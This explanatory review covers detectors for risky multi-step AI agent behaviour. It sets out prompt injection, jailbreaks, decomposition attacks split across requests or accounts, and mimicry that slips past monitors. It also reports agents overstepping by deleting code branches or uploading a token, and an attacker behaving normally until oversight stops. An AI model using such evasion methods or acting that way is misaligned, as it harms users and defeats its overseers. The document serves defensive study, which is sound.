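# Detecting risky multi-step behaviour in AI agents, and how detectors fare against attackers who adapt

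## Agents, detectors and attackers: the basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools. It can search a mailbox, open files, run commands or send a payment, and after each result it chooses what to do next. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle paperwork. Because agents act as well as write, an error or misuse can move money or delete data before anyone reads the agent's reply. Developers therefore run detectors, which are programs that monitor what an agent is doing and score how likely it is to be harmful. Attackers are people who want harmful work done and look for ways to evade the detectors.

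### How an agent works and what its run records

Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The loop needs ordinary software around the model, called a harness. The harness gives the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model then writes either a reply or a tool call, which names a tool and the values to use with it. If the model writes a call, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model reads everything so far and writes again, until it produces a final reply.

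The ordered record of all this is the run, also called a transcript, trace or trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the last three terms interchangeably for the complete record of outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, represents a run as a sequence of steps t₁, …, tₙ, where each step tᵢ = (aᵢ, oᵢ) pairs an action with the resulting observation. What the agent reports at the end may differ from what happened. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

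The example from here on is an invented run in which a clerk at a small firm asks an agent to check a printing company's invoice against the firm's order.

1. The agent opens the invoice, which shows an amount of €2,400, today as the due date and a bank account number.
2. It looks up the order. The amounts match.
3. It opens the firm's record for the printer, which lists a different account number.
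4. It changes the record to the number on the invoice.
5. It pays €2,400 to that account.
6. It replies that the invoice matches the order.

Each of these actions is routine in an accounts department. Suppliers change banks, and firms pay matching invoices on the day they fall due. But the clerk asked for a check, and the money has gone to an account nobody confirmed. The final reply is true but doesn't mention the payment.

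*SafetyDrift* (2026) formally defines this pattern as a run in which safe(aₜ | contextₜ) is true at every step t, where the context is the step's immediate surroundings, yet the run as a whole violates a safety rule. *AgentDoG* defines a run as unsafe exactly when at least one step is unsafe. These definitions conflict less than they seem to, because the verdict on a step depends on how much of the run the judge has seen. Step 5 is harmless to someone who sees only a payment to a supplier on file, but plainly wrong to someone who has also read the clerk's request and steps 3 and 4. The labelling rules in *StepGuard* (2026) depend on that wider view. They count an action as unsafe if it exceeds the authorised scope or relies on untrusted information, but do not treat a sensitive tool as unsafe in itself. *SafetyDrift*'s conclusion that step-by-step monitors cannot catch such runs therefore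 holds for a monitor that sees each step alone, but not for one that also sees the earlier steps.

### Four sources of risk

The same six steps could come about in four ways.

The clerk may be a thief who has forged the invoice and wants the agent to pay it. If the model refuses a plain request, the clerk may try a jailbreak, which is a user's attempt to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. *AgentDoG* puts open requests for harm and jailbreaks in one category because the user intends the harm in both.

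A more careful thief never mentions the fraud. One request corrects a supplier's bank details, another lists the invoices due this week, and a third pays one of them. Splitting a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless is called a decomposition attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) provides a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks, which a language model split so that no single piece contains both the capability and the particular values that make the task harmful. Three guard models (language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe) checked the pieces without seeing the parent task or the neighbouring pieces. The researchers also checked whether people agreed with the guard models' benign labels on a random sample of 150 pieces. If the thief also spreads the requests over separate sessions, no single run contains the whole plan.

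In the third case, an honest clerk receives an invoice from a dishonest sender. The invoice contains instructions addressed to whatever agent reads it, and the agent follows them. This is prompt injection, in which instructions planted in material the agent reads redirect it to an attacker's goal. Some writers call this indirect prompt injection and use "direct" for instructions hidden in the user's own message. *AgentDoG* lists other places where instructions can be hidden, including tool descriptions and tool outputs.

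Finally, there may be no attacker at all. Suppose the invoice is genuine, the printer really has changed banks, and the agent paid because it took "check" to include "settle". *AgentDoG* classes this kind of failure as an unconfirmed or over-privileged action, and gives spending money without consent as an example. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of a classifier for its coding agent, gives real cases from an internal log. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic distinguishes overeager agents, which understand the goal but go further than the user would approve, from agents that make honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a private test copy. It also lists agents that pursue a goal of their own, though it wrote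 that it did not then see this in practice. That statement is now dated. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) pointed to recent incidents in which AI systems did not behave as intended, including one during testing by the authors' own institute, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

The payment call in step 5 could be identical in all four cases, so a detector cannot tell from the call alone who wanted the money moved. A detector that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes has a good chance of catching planted instructions and overeager agents. It is much less useful when the user is the thief, because the payment is what the user wanted. At each step, the guard model in *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) first checks whether the user's request is harmful and whether the proposed action is linked to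 a third party's attack, then judges the action.

### What a detector reads, when it reads it, and what follows

A detector can examine the text of a run, which includes the user's requests, the agent's tool calls, the results the tools returned, and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). It can also examine activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Guard models and prompted monitors (general language models instructed to rate an agent's behaviour) read the text. Probes, which are small classifiers, read activations, either from the agent's own model or, as in *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026), from a second model that processes the recorded run.

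More evidence does not always make a detector better. The classifier that Anthropic built for its coding agent receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's prose so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removed tool results because planted instructions arrive there. In Anthropic's tests, restoring both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only tool calls let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Without tool results, the classifier cannot tell where a value came from. In the invoice run, it would receive a request to check and a call to pay, which is probably enough for a block, but it would have no record that the account number came from the invoice.

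OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) seems to show the opposite. In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. But OpenAI tested whether a monitor could predict properties such as bias or reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), where the reasons behind an answer matter a lot. Anthropic tested whether an action went beyond what the user had allowed, and most of the evidence for that is in the action itself. Anthropic considers the two approaches complementary.

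Detectors differ as much in when they check a run as in what evidence they use. Mou and colleagues check every tool call before it executes, and write the check as yₜ = f(aₜ, Hₜ, u, T), where the label yₜ for the proposed action aₜ depends on the history Hₜ of earlier steps, the user's request u and the tool specifications T. The detector in *AgentDoG* judges the run as a whole, including the middle steps that a check of the last message would miss. A verdict on the finished invoice run can start an investigation, but only after the €2,400 has been sent. Systems in use often check only some steps, to save time. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, can read files and edit those inside the project without a classifier check. Under a similar rule, the invoice run would first be checked at step 4. The defence in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) acts earlier than any of these checks, compressing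 the run so far into an internal safety signal that steers the model before it writes its next action.

Once a detector raises a flag, the system around it can stop the run, refuse the one action, or log the run for later review. If it refuses the action, it returns the reason to the agent, which then looks for another way. Mou and colleagues prefer this because stopping the run also ends the user's legitimate task. Anthropic's system refuses and lets the agent continue, but hands over to a human after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes successive layers for the company's internal traffic, starting with activation probes and a reviewing model, followed by automated investigation and then people.

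Asking a human for approval is often a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study for the same article, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their prompts, and 13.6% of them refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no real project at risk, so the gap may be smaller among people who do.

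### Measuring detection

Suppose researchers give a detector 1,000 recorded runs, 100 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful runs that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Some papers instead report the false-negative rate, which is the remaining 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Of these measures, only precision depends on how common harmful runs are, and it falls as they become rarer.

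F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.71 in this example. Macro-F1 is the average of that score and the F1 for the harmless class, which is 0.96 here, so macro-F1 is 0.84. Accuracy can make a detector look better than it is when one class is large. This detector labels 93.5% of the runs correctly, but one that never flagged anything would still reach 90%.

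All these figures are for one threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more harmful runs but also flags more harmless ones. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds as the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the detector ranks 85,500 of them correctly, counting each tie as half. Two detectors with the same AUROC can still catch very different shares of harmful runs at the very low false-positive rates that a busy service needs.

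Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per action or per run. Anthropic reports that its classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If an agent takes 100 checked actions in a run and errors are independent, about a third of harmless runs will contain at least one wrongful block. That is tolerable if a block leads to only one retry, but not if every block ends the run.

Tests with attackers often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. This rate measures the agent and its detector together. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the classifier on. With the permission checks off, the average success rate was already 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

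### Attackers who adapt

In the simplest tests, researchers try the same fixed set of attacks on every detector. An adaptive attacker instead tailors the attack to a particular defence, using knowledge of it or feedback from it. How much this helps depends on what the attacker knows and what feedback they can get.

| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| None | Attacks prepared without regard to the detector |
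| General | The fact that a detector exists, and perhaps its type or its published rules |
| Feedback | Repeated attempts, with a sign each time of whether the detector flagged them, or even its score |
| Partial access | Some of its parts, such as its instructions or training data, or a similar model to practise on |
| Full access | The detector itself: its instructions, threshold and internal parameters |

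An attacker may know the agent well and the detector not at all, or the reverse, so a careful study states what the attacker knows about each and how many attempts the attacker gets. The feedback from each attempt also depends on the source of risk. A dishonest clerk sees each refusal immediately and can rephrase the request, while the forger who emailed the invoice may learn only whether the money arrived.

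Many published tests sit near the top of the table. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that it did not include in its test, so its result shows how well the attacks transfer to new targets but not what an attacker could do by working on those targets directly. A pilot with the safety company Apollo Research came closer to adaptation. As Anthropic describes it, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs and gave Anthropic the ones that the classifier missed. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, including with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Keeping some attacks secret shows that the defender did not merely memorise the test. A fully adaptive test would add another round in which the attackers adapt to the strengthened classifier.

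## What theory and older intrusion detection lead one to expect

### Adding up evidence over steps

A single payment to a supplier is weak evidence of fraud, but weak evidence can add up. Suppose that one run in a thousand is misuse, so the odds before anyone looks are 1 to 999. Suppose also that each step is twice as likely in a misuse run as in a harmless one. If the steps are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio every time:

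odds after n steps = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, where rₜ = P(stepₜ | misuse) ÷ P(stepₜ | harmless)

After one step the odds of misuse are 2 to 999, too low to justify an alarm. After five they are 32 to 999, a probability of about 3%. After ten they are 1,024 to 999, or about even, and after fifteen the probability of misuse is 97%. A detector that judged each step without using the earlier ones would get the same weak ratio of 2 every time. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this idea to build a test for players in games. In each round, the test divides the probability of a player's action under a suspected strategy by its probability under the expected one, and it accumulates these ratios. Because a detector rarely has one specific strategy to suspect, the paper also averages the ratios over a range of plausible ones.

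The multiplication fails when steps depend on one another. If misuse makes an agent twice as likely to open a folder, and every agent that opens it reads all nine files inside, the file reads add no evidence of misuse. A detector that counted each of the ten steps as a separate factor of two would multiply the odds by 1,024 instead of 2, overstating them by a factor of 512. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) states more generally that correlated actions do not supply additional independent trials.

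| Ten steps | Combined ratio | Odds of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Each twice as likely under misuse, all independent | 1,024 | 1,024 to 999 |
| The first twice as likely, the other nine follow from it | 2 | 2 to 999 |
| Each as likely under misuse as in harmless work, given the steps before it | 1 | 1 to 999 |

Dependence between actions can also help the detector. Suppose that half of honest runs and half of fraudulent runs include a change to a supplier's bank details, and that the same is true of payments. Neither action alone then helps to tell fraudulent runs from honest ones. But if the two occur together in 5% of honest runs and 45% of fraudulent ones, seeing both multiplies the odds of fraud by nine. This is probably the better argument for reading whole runs, since the harm in the invoice run came from a change followed by a payment.

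The correct ratio for a step therefore depends on everything before it. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates one ratio for the whole sequence of scores so far. The method is designed to detect runs that will end in a wrong answer rather than misuse, but the mathematics is the same.

An attacker who understands this will try to hold every ratio at 1. To do so, the attacker has to reproduce the whole joint pattern of harmless work, at least as far as the detector can observe it. Singh notes that copying only the average rates is not enough, because the combinations can still reveal the attack. If the attacker reproduces the whole pattern, the odds stay at 1 to 999, and no test on those observations can do better than guessing. Whether an attacker can do this and still cause harm depends on the task. The thief in the invoice example, for instance, still has to get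 the account number changed. Behaving normally is much easier when the attacker doesn't need to do harm yet. Singh's main theorem concerns an attacker who behaves normally until the evaluators certify the system and stop watching.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

If 20 of 10,000 runs were harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 18 of the harmful runs and 499 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Its precision would be 18 out of 517, or about 3.5%, so a reviewer would read nearly 28 false alarms for every harmful run flagged.

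An alarm multiplies the odds that a case is risky by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, from 1:499 to 18:499. Perfect recall would add two true alarms and leave precision below 4%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.18% would make true and false alarms about equally common. Running a second detector of the same quality on only the flagged cases would raise precision to about 39% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but two language models that read the same text may well make the same mistakes.

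*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) worked through this problem for the older field that looks for break-ins in computers' activity logs. Its example site has a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to a break-in. Even if a detector caught all of them, it could falsely flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a system. The article also compared detectors using their published results. Several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best came close to the target.

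False alarms are a problem partly because they make people lose trust in a detector. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms and relied instead on studies of power stations, mills and ships. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

Acting on every alarm takes a lot of resources, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* therefore analyses policies for how long to wait before responding to alarms. Waiting works better against an intruder who lingers in a system than against an agent that pays an invoice at its fifth step. But low precision is easier to tolerate when a false alarm requires only a retry or a second model's time than when one security officer has to handle the alarms, as in Axelsson's scenario.

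### Checking at every step

Errors at each step add up over a run, as the figures for Anthropic's classifier showed. If a detector flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it flags at least one step in 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5% of harmless 50-step runs. To keep that share to 5%, it could flag only about 0.1% of harmless steps. The share is lower when errors cluster in the same runs. If the detector flags every step in 1% of harmless runs and none in the rest, it flags only 1% of harmless runs.

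Sadhuka and colleagues control the false-alarm rate per run. They take a set of runs with good outcomes, record each run's highest alarm score, and set the threshold above nearly all of these scores. Because the method counts each run as one data point, the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. The method needs at least log δ ÷ log(1 − α) good runs, where α is the guaranteed false-alarm rate and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If δ is 5%, guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 5% takes 59 runs, and guaranteeing 0.1% takes 2,995. The guarantee no longer holds if new good runs stop resembling those used to set the threshold, for instance because users have found a new kind of work for the agent.

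A detector that could compute the likelihood ratio exactly would not need these calibration runs. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, the ratio on a harmless run has at most a 1-in-k chance of ever reaching k, regardless of the run's length or any dependence between its steps. A threshold of 1,000 would therefore limit false alarms to 0.1% of harmless runs, and the ten doublings in the first example would just reach it. Singh uses the same inequality, again without assuming independence, to limit how often evaluators wrongly certify a system with a high failure rate. However, limiting false alarms on harmless runs does not guarantee any level of recall, which an attacker tries to reduce.

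### Lessons from system calls

Security researchers faced much the same problem with ordinary programs in the 1990s. A program opens files and starts other programs through system calls to the operating system, much as an agent acts through tool calls. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded the system calls that the mail program sendmail made while handling 112 test messages, and stored which calls followed which within a short window. With a window of six calls, more than 1.5 million calls yielded only about 1,500 patterns.

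The researchers then counted mismatches in new recordings of four kinds of successful break-in, three through sendmail and one through a printing program, which had its own store of patterns. With the longest window, between 0.3% and 5.3% of the sequences were abnormal. So a detector built without any examples of attacks can still detect one from the order of routine actions.

The results have limits that matter for agents. A mail-forwarding loop, a fault rather than an attack, scored 2.3%, more than some of the break-ins. Normal sendmail scored zero, but the researchers had added normal patterns to the store whenever they found a mismatch, so that zero is not a measured false-positive rate. They expected the method to miss intruders who use another person's account, and attacks during which the program makes only its usual calls. The method also ignored the values in each call, so in the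 invoice run such a detector would register a changed record and a payment but not the account number.

Forrest and colleagues also relied on most programs having fixed code, which makes their calls repetitive. An agent chooses its next call anew for each request. Its normal behaviour is therefore much more varied, so a detector that stores normal patterns would probably either flag too much or accept too much.

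Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied a descendant of this detector from the attacker's side. They assumed an attacker who knows how the detector works and can approximate its store of normal patterns from similar machines. Under these assumptions, they found a variant of a known attack that produced no mismatches. They called this a mimicry attack because the harmful sequence passes for the program's ordinary behaviour. The detector measured only the order of calls, so the attacker didn't need to match anything else.

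The detector forced Wagner and Soto to give up parts of the original attack and settle for a different harmful result. They tried only one attack on one program, and they checked their sequence against the stored patterns without running it on a protected machine. This shows a weakness but not how often attackers could exploit it. They advised designers to examine the values in each call as well as the order of calls, and to keep the set of accepted behaviour as small as possible. They also wanted every proposal for a new detector to include an analysis of how attackers might evade it.

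### Harm assembled from permitted parts

Unlike mimicry, a decomposition attack can work without disguising the harmful sequence. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give a general argument for why this works in *LLM Censorship*. They write a forbidden result as w = S({e₁, …, eₙ}), where each e is a part and S is the structure that joins the parts. A filter that checks one answer at a time can confirm that each part is permitted, but it has no access to S or to the other parts, which the user may have requested in separate conversations. Forbidding smaller and smaller parts does not solve the problem, because every text breaks down into letters and a model that could not write letters would be useless.

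The argument assumes that the user knows the structure and which parts to request. Glukhov and colleagues concede that this can make the attack pointless, because someone who can spell out a forbidden text letter by letter already has the text. The risk is greatest when the user has the plan but lacks the knowledge or skill needed to produce the parts.

A follow-up, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), measures harm by what the attacker learns. If the responses raise the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question from p to q, the leakage is q × log(q ÷ p). A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts a hundred times as much as one from 0.001 to 0.009, although both are ninefold. The paper also proves that any mechanism guaranteed to cap leakage loses some usefulness, because honest users want much of the same information.

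Agents weaken the assumption that the user must combine the parts. The 2023 paper already noted that a tool might combine them, and an agent leaves results in files and databases where later requests can use them. When the careful thief splits the invoice fraud into three requests, the supplier's record connects them.

The natural way to catch misuse split across requests is to keep past requests and judge them together. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case in which people seeking remote jobs under false identities asked language models separately for cover letters and answers to interview questions. Each request looks like ordinary job-hunting, so a defender who judged them one at a time would miss the scheme. Brown and colleagues assume that each user has a stable account, which lets the defender link that user's requests.

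*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens without stable accounts. Three accounts that each request one part of a harmful task may belong to three strangers, or to one person who collects all three answers. If the service receives identical requests in identical order either way, a detector that works from those requests must treat both cases alike. Reading the model's activations does not help, because they derive from the same requests. A detector with memory can work out that the three parts would complete a harmful task, but not whether anyone has put them together.

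The defender can still stop some attacks by blocking requests, but this also blocks harmless ones. Suppose that attack requests are indistinguishable from harmless requests for the same parts, and that attackers get one try. Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable attack success rate is then 1 − B/D, or zero once B reaches D. Here B is the expected number of harmless requests the defender blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. If there is one harmful task, and its least-requested part has 20 harmless lookalikes, a defender willing to block five of them on average can stop a quarter of attacks. The defender can stop more attacks while blocking the same number of harmless requests if honest users return under recognisable accounts and attackers use new ones. Retries undo the benefit of blocking, because the chance that at least one request gets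 through grows with each try, just as false alarms accumulate over many checks. A request that passes 30% of the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the defender needs evidence or constraints from outside the requests, such as reliable links between identities, obstacles to creating new ones, or control over how answers are used. They model a service that gives out answers and cannot see how they are used afterwards. An agent inside a company may leave better evidence. A change to a supplier's bank details ends up in one record whichever account requests it, so a detector that reads the record's history before each payment can connect the change to the payment.

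### Judging a defence by its strongest attacker

Wagner and Soto gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector, following a long tradition in security. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer, held that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon expressed the same idea as "the enemy knows the system". This principle arguably applies to detectors too, because their workings are hard to hide. Axelsson thought it impossible to keep detection rules secret from intruders once a product was on the market, and Wagner and Soto expected the code of any popular detector to leak.

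The principle fits detectors less well than ciphers because a detector has nothing quite like a key. A company can keep its threshold and model parameters private, but an attacker learns a little about them from each refusal or success. Forrest and colleagues hoped that differences between sites would partly serve as a key. Each site would have its own store of normal patterns, so a break-in that succeeded at one might fail at another. Wagner and Soto replied that similar machines should have similar stores, though they did not measure whether the differences would stop an attacker.

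The common objection to this standard is that most real attackers are weaker. Many run other people's scripts and never study the defence. Wagner and Soto accepted this, and wrote that it was unclear how serious a threat mimicry would be in practice. But scripts also let unskilled attackers use techniques developed by more skilled ones. The script Wagner and Soto examined already included a countermeasure to a common protection and used it by default.

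Suppose that 95% of attackers are unskilled and a detector catches 90% of their runs, but only 10% of the runs of the skilled 5%. If all attackers are equally active, recall is 86%. Once somebody packages the skilled method so that anyone can use it, recall can fall towards 10% without any change in the detector. Only experiments with adaptive attackers can show how low recall on skilled attacks is. A company that lets agents make irreversible payments should plan for 10% recall, even if 86% is a fair estimate of the detector's current performance.

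## Experiments on manipulating agents into harmful tasks

How much a detector has to catch depends on how often agents carry out harmful tasks. Researchers measure this by giving agents such tasks in a test environment, where the tools can't hurt anyone, and counting how often the agents carry them out.

### Open requests and simple jailbreaks

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of what agents do when the user openly asks for something criminal. It contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, expanded to 440 by leaving out details or adding a hint about the first tool to use. Each task requires two to eight tools. In one published example, the user asks the agent to find a passport forger and order a passport. The harmless version of this task asks the agent to find a consulate's website and report a lost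 passport.

Handwritten checks do most of the scoring. In the forged passport task, code checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and emailed the forger's address. A language model decides only whether the email orders a passport. The agent earns part of the score for each check it passes, so an agent that agrees to help but does the task badly scores low. A separate judge counts refusals.

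| Model (2024) | Refusals, plain request | Harm score, plain request | Refusals, jailbreak | Harm score, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 16% | 4% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 48% | 14% | 73% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1% | 82% | 0% | 81% |

The jailbreak was a single template, written for chatbots and lightly adapted to agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned it mainly on one task outside the main test and used the same text against every model, so the attack relied on almost no knowledge of the target model. Mistral Large 2 carried out harmful tasks almost as readily without the jailbreak.

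Jailbroken agents can carry out harmful tasks nearly as well as harmless ones. On the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, against 82% on harmless versions of the tasks. The gap was slightly larger for GPT-4o, which scored 84.2% against 89.9%. A short instruction to refuse harmful requests cut GPT-4o's score under the jailbreak from 72.7% to 9.5%, but it barely affected Mistral Large 2. Nobody had retuned the jailbreak template against that instruction, so an attacker who did would probably score higher than 9.5%.

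These models are now several generations old, and scores for 2026 models are scattered and hard to compare. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a 30% violation rate on AgentHarm without any jailbreak. The same model's rate on harmful chat requests rounds to zero, so a model that refuses harmful questions may still carry out harmful tasks. Newer models don't always do better. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published five months earlier, reports 14% on AgentHarm with reasoning on and 4% with it off.

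*Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, refused 84.1% of AgentHarm tasks, about the same share as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. It also reports 95.5% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, but the two figures aren't comparable because that model received the tasks as chat messages and the researchers counted its refusals by searching for words such as "harmful".

Developers also seem to be moving to other tests. The contents list of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes neither AgentHarm nor AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark described below. Anthropic runs its own tests of malicious coding and computer use. In September 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused such requests about as often as its other recent models. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused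 more legitimate ones.

Harmless twins remain useful because an agent can score well on safety by doing very little. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks whose required path includes a harmful action. The open-weight and "flagship" models in the study took that action in 71% to 92% of tasks without reasoning, and in 18% to 52% with it. Nearly all of them completed more than 90% of the harmless twins. Five proprietary models took the harmful action far less often, but three of them completed only 24% to 66% of the twins. GPT-6.1 Sol at high reasoning effort took it in 0.2% of tasks, mostly because it repeated itself until it hit the step limit in 93% of them, so its low rate is weak evidence that it would refuse.

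In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), agents from OpenAI's GPT-6 family controlled robots. None of them refused a task or asked for confirmation, even when the instruction was explicitly harmful, and between 72% and 94% of episodes ended in an unsafe state. GPT-6 Astra's rate of unsafe outcomes rose with reasoning effort, from 72% at low effort to 94% at high effort. This need not contradict *SEAM*, because reasoning can help an agent notice a harm but also helps it complete a harmful task it hasn't refused. The samples look small, since the success rates of 81.8% and 90.9% on injected instructions match nine and ten successes out of eleven.

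Simple jailbreak templates are also a poor test of the best-defended models of 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. They tested requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, so the costs may differ for agents carrying out ordinary fraud.

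### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

In *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the user is honest and the attacker is a third party. The benchmark has four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and planted tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. The benchmark pairs every user task with every planted task in the same setting. The workspace originally had 40 user tasks and 6 planted ones, giving 240 of the benchmark's 629 cases. *SecOPD* (2026) used a version with 949 cases, with all the additions in the workspace.

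In each case, the attacker's instructions sit somewhere an outsider could plausibly put them, such as the body of an email. The agent then works on the user's task with tools that maintain state, so a transfer changes the account balance. Afterwards, code checks that state to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and, separately, whether it completed the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection strong enough to fool the agent might also fool the judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark also gives agents the attacker's tasks as ordinary user requests, which shows whether an agent could do them at all.

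In 2024 a generic attack text succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it addressed the user and the model by their correct names. Using a wrong name roughly halved the rate. An off-the-shelf injection detector cut the success rate to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed noticeably fewer user tasks. Having the model choose its tools before it read outside material cut the rate to 7.5%. That defence fails when the user's task already needs the tools the attacker wants, as in 17% of the cases. For example, an agent asked to pay an invoice must have access to the payment tool.

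By September 2026 most leading models resisted AgentDojo's original planted tasks. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with three different injections per case and counted a case as a success if any of the three worked. They then added planted tasks that look more like the user's own task. For example, when the user wants a recurring payment of 50 to an account, an original planted task is to change the user's password. The new ones include scheduling the same payment for the wrong day and raising it to 51.

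| Model | Original planted tasks | Errors resembling the user's task | Harms resembling the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |

The low figures in the first column therefore partly reflect the choice of targets. A model may have learned to ignore only instructions that obviously abandon the user's request. Scoring may also explain part of the gap, because Gong and colleagues counted a matching tool call as success for the new targets but required a change in the environment for the original ones. Many of the errors would also do little damage, such as a payment one day late. The result is still a problem for detectors, because a run with one altered amount uses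 the same tools in the same order as an unaltered run.

None of these results are directly comparable with the 2024 figures, because Gong and colleagues used plain instructions without the earlier attack's wrapping. Wording can greatly change how often an attack succeeds, so a single AgentDojo score means little without a description of the attack. xAI reported a 33% attack success rate on AgentDojo for Grok 4.20, up from 5% or less for Grok 4.1, but did not name the attack it used. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) also tested Grok 4.20 on AgentDojo's tools and found that plain injected commands worked at most 0.1% of the time, but injections built around a trigger worked for all nine kinds of goal in the study.

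A broader benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), found that injections compromised 19.6% of attacked runs on average across 19 models, several of them old or small. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the more resistant, at 8.4%, but its success rate on users' own tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. An attacker who only wants to disrupt someone's work may therefore not need the injection to succeed.

### A corrupted agent among several

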